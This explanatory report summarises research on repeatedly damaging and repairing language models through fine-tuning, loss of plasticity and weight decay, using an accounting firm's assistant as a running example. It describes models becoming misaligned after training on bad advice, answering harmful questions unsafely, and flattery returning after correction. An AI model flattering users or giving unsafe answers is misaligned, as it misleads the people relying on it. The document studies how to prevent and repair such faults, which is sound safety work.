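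Correcting a model also does not reliably protect it from later damage. When Tagade and colleagues reversed the order, training Qwen on correct advice before the bad financial advice, the model ended up more misaligned than it did without the earlier training. Training a model to recognize its own summaries protected it most consistently, and never made the outcome substantially worse in any model they tested. The training material that best repairs a model may therefore be a poor choice for preventing later damage.

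### Repeated rounds in language models

In one experiment, correcting a model at first seemed to make it less likely to go wrong again. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained Qwen2.5-14B on bad financial advice, then on good advice, then on bad advice again. The model recovered within 40 good examples and stayed well behaved during the second round of bad ones.

The resistance came from a difference in answer length. The good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when the researchers matched their lengths, the second round of bad advice made the model misbehave again. The researchers also report in their abstract that the rapid recovery largely disappeared, but their detailed results mainly support the loss of resistance.

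The accounting firm could make the same mistake, because a candid reply that lists the missing costs in a budget will be longer than a sentence of praise. If flattery doesn't return after later training, the firm might conclude that the correction is durable when the result depends on the length of its examples. To check whether length explains the result, it would have to repeat the test with candid and flattering examples of similar length.

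Rao and colleagues also tracked the direction of the adapter's weight changes during training, because earlier work had linked a sudden turn in that direction to the onset of misalignment. They found no turn that consistently matched a change in behavior. The changes became more erratic in later phases, but the model still learned both kinds of advice.

Results from a longer series of repairs are less hopeful. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) first compared six ways of restoring safety after a single round of damage. Direct preference optimization restored safety best in most cases, but it also reduced general ability the most, with a clear drop in Llama-3.1-8B and little change in Gemma-2-9B.

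This seems to conflict with the CapTrack result, in which preference optimization caused much less drift than instruction tuning. But the two experiments used different training material, and CapTrack's models had not undergone harmful training immediately beforehand. The method alone evidently does not determine how much ability a model loses. In one case that Zhang and colleagues describe, an ordinary low-rank adapter reduced Llama's average score on four general tests from 77.5 to 55.8, partly because the model stopped following the required answer format.

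They then ran five rounds of damage and repair on Llama, this time using *odds ratio preference optimization* (ORPO) throughout. ORPO combines supervised training on the preferred reply with a term that favors that reply over the rejected one. Unlike direct preference optimization, it does not compare the new model with an earlier version. They measured safety by the share of 1,900 harmful questions that the model answered unsafely, and repeated the experiment with three sets of repair examples.

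| Repair examples | Result over five rounds |
|---|---|
| 950 pairs of replies covering 19 kinds of harm | Strong repair at first, but the share of unsafe answers after each repair crept up |
| 500 pairs covering 10 kinds of harm | Unsafe answers fell only from 74% to 63% in the first round, then settled at about 77% |
| Refusals to the same questions that did the damage | Best repair, but unsafe answers after each repair still rose before leveling off |

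General ability fell modestly with all three sets. With the first and third sets, both harmful and corrective training changed the model less with each round. This could be an early sign that the model was losing its ability to learn. The model could also have learned both kinds of reply and been settling into a mixture, as the assistant did when the firm's new examples contradicted the replayed ones. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

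Some of the decline may come from the training recipe. The researchers merged an adapter into the weights after each of the ten stages, and Shuttleworth and colleagues found that merging adapters one after another caused increasing forgetting. They also used their software's default settings, whereas Joshi and colleagues avoided most forgetting in several tasks by tuning the learning rate and batch size. The model also had to reverse its behavior ten times, which is harsher than correcting flattery one year and carelessness with private data the next, as the accounting firm might.

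Unneeded repairs can also do harm. Gemma resisted most attempts to make it unsafe, and when Zhang and colleagues applied safety training to the largely undamaged copies, three of the six methods made them less safe. The firm should therefore confirm that a fault has returned before repeating the correction.

### When a network stops learning

Besides forgetting old skills, a network can suffer *loss of plasticity*, in which it gradually loses the ability to learn anything new. Such a model might keep its old skills and still fail to respond to a correction.

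*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated loss of plasticity in three settings. In the first, an image classifier learned a long series of tasks, each requiring it to distinguish two kinds of object, such as cats and houses. Each task had 1,200 training pictures, and the network went through them 250 times. Because the tasks were equally hard on average, any decline had to come from the network. It reached up to 88% accuracy on the early tasks, but by the 2,000th it did about as well as a linear network or worse. A linear network has no hidden layers and can only add up weighted inputs. The decline occurred at every learning rate tested, although some rates delayed it.

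In the second setting, a larger classifier learned to recognize 100 kinds of object, five at a time. It kept training on all the old pictures, so forgetting could not explain a decline. At each stage, the researchers compared it with a network trained from scratch on the same pictures. Up to about 40 kinds, the continually trained network did better, presumably because its earlier learning helped. After that it fell behind, and with all 100 kinds its accuracy was 5% lower.

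In the third setting, a simulated ant-shaped robot learned to walk by reinforcement learning. The training method was *proximal policy optimization*, which developers also use to train language models on human feedback. The robot's performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, even though the task had not changed, and after 20 million steps it failed in every attempt. When the researchers instead changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps, the robot adapted worse after each change.

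Inside the networks, the weights grew, the units became more alike, and many units became dormant. A simple unit shows why dormancy is hard to reverse. Many networks use units whose output is

max(0, weighted sum of inputs + bias)

Suppose a unit has one input, which always lies between 0 and 1, a weight of 1 and a bias of −5. The sum is negative for every input, so the output is always zero. A small change in the weight or bias leaves the output at zero, so both gradients are zero and gradient descent never changes either value. Most language models use smoother units, whose gradients are rarely exactly zero, so this failure may be less common in them.

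### Remedies for lost plasticity

The simplest remedy Dohare and colleagues tested is *L2 regularization*, which penalizes large weights and so pulls every weight slightly toward zero at each step. With it, the classifier kept improving over at least 5,000 tasks. A second method, *Shrink and Perturb*, also adds a little random noise to the weights. Some popular techniques worsened the loss of plasticity, including Adam, the optimizer used to train most language models.

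Their own method, *continual backpropagation*, replaces units that the network hardly uses. After each training step, the program updates a score for every hidden unit:

new score = 0.99 × old score + 0.01 × |output| × sum of |outgoing weights|

A unit with an output of 0.5 and outgoing weights of 0.2 and −0.4 adds 0.5 × (0.2 + 0.4) = 0.3 to its score at that step. A dormant unit adds nothing, so its score decays toward zero. From time to time, the program picks the unit with the lowest score, gives it new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so the replacement does not change the network's answers at that moment. The program then protects the new unit from replacement for a fixed number of steps, because its low score would otherwise get it replaced immediately.

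The method needs to replace very few units. In the experiment with 100 kinds of object, it replaced about one of the last layer's 512 units every 200 steps, and the network lost no plasticity. In the walking task, the method worked best with slight L2 regularization.

These networks were tiny compared with a language model, and they trained for very long on changing tasks. Dohare and colleagues write that a systematic study of large language models would have cost too much, and that loss of plasticity may not occur at all over a small number of tasks. Size may also help, since in their tests on scrambled pictures of digits the narrowest network lost the most plasticity, though even the widest lost some. Ten corrections to a model with billions of weights are very different from 2,000 tasks on a small classifier. The experiments show that ordinary training can make a network less able to learn,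 but not when that would happen to an assistant.

### Language models that are harder to change

The clearest evidence from language models concerns how pretraining affects later fine-tuning. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of the open model OLMo-1B, one pretrained on 2.3 trillion tokens and the other on 3 trillion. After the same kind of instruction tuning, the version with more pretraining scored over 2% worse on several standard tests.

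They call this *catastrophic overtraining* and attribute it to the weights becoming more sensitive to any change, including fine-tuning. This fits Rofin and colleagues' finding that pretraining can leave a model at a sharper point, where later steps do more damage. Overtraining also differs from the capacity limit that Marek and colleagues found, in which a full model can learn new material only by losing old material. The networks in Dohare's experiments became too rigid to learn, whereas an overtrained language model may be too easily disturbed. Either way, a correction would leave the firm with a worse assistant than it could have had.

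One setting chosen before pretraining seems to make later training more effective. *Weight decay* does much the same job as L2 regularization. After each gradient step, the optimizer also subtracts

learning rate × decay × old weight

With a learning rate of 0.001 and the usual weight decay of 0.1, every weight shrinks by 0.01% per step. If the training data no longer affected a weight, it would fall to about 37% of its size in 10,000 steps, or to nearly zero with a decay of 1.

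Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, pretrained models with 0.5 to 4 billion weights at different levels of weight decay and fine-tuned each on 12 tasks, including reasoning, common sense and safety. A decay above 0.1 gave better results after fine-tuning in every model group. For the reasoning tasks, the best value was 1.0 for models pretrained on 20 tokens per weight and 0.3 for a model pretrained on 140.

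A developer who looked only at the pretraining loss could have picked the wrong version. In the model with 140 tokens per weight, the loss was 2.609 with a decay of 0.1, 2.621 with 0.3 and 2.706 with 1.0, but the versions with decays of 0.3 and 1.0 both did noticeably better after fine-tuning than the version with 0.1. The researchers found that stronger decay made topics and sentiments easier to separate in a model's internal representations and made the model fit the exact text of its pretraining less closely. Either effect could make later learning easier.

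Han and colleagues measured plasticity by a model's score after one round of fine-tuning. That score also reflects how good the model was before fine-tuning, and it can't show whether the advantage would last through repeated corrections. They expect that, for very large models with very long pretraining, the benefit of a lower pretraining loss may outweigh the gain in plasticity. A model that learns a correction more easily may also lose it more easily in later training, but they did not test this.

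A firm that has already deployed its assistant cannot change the decay used in pretraining, but it can choose where each correction begins. Suppose it makes five corrections over several years, with 1,000 examples each. If it builds each correction on the last, the assistant goes through five rounds of training on 5,000 examples in total. If it instead returns to a saved original each time and trains on all the corrections so far, it uses 1,000 examples the first time, 2,000 the second, and 15,000 altogether. That is three times as much training, but still a small amount, and the assistant in use has never gone through more than one round of correction.

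The firm would also have to retrain the original on later material such as the new tax rules. Dohare's classifier with a long history was the better learner up to 40 kinds of object, but the worse one after that. Building on the latest version may likewise work better for the first few corrections, and the firm could find out when to stop by occasionally training both the original and the latest version and comparing them.
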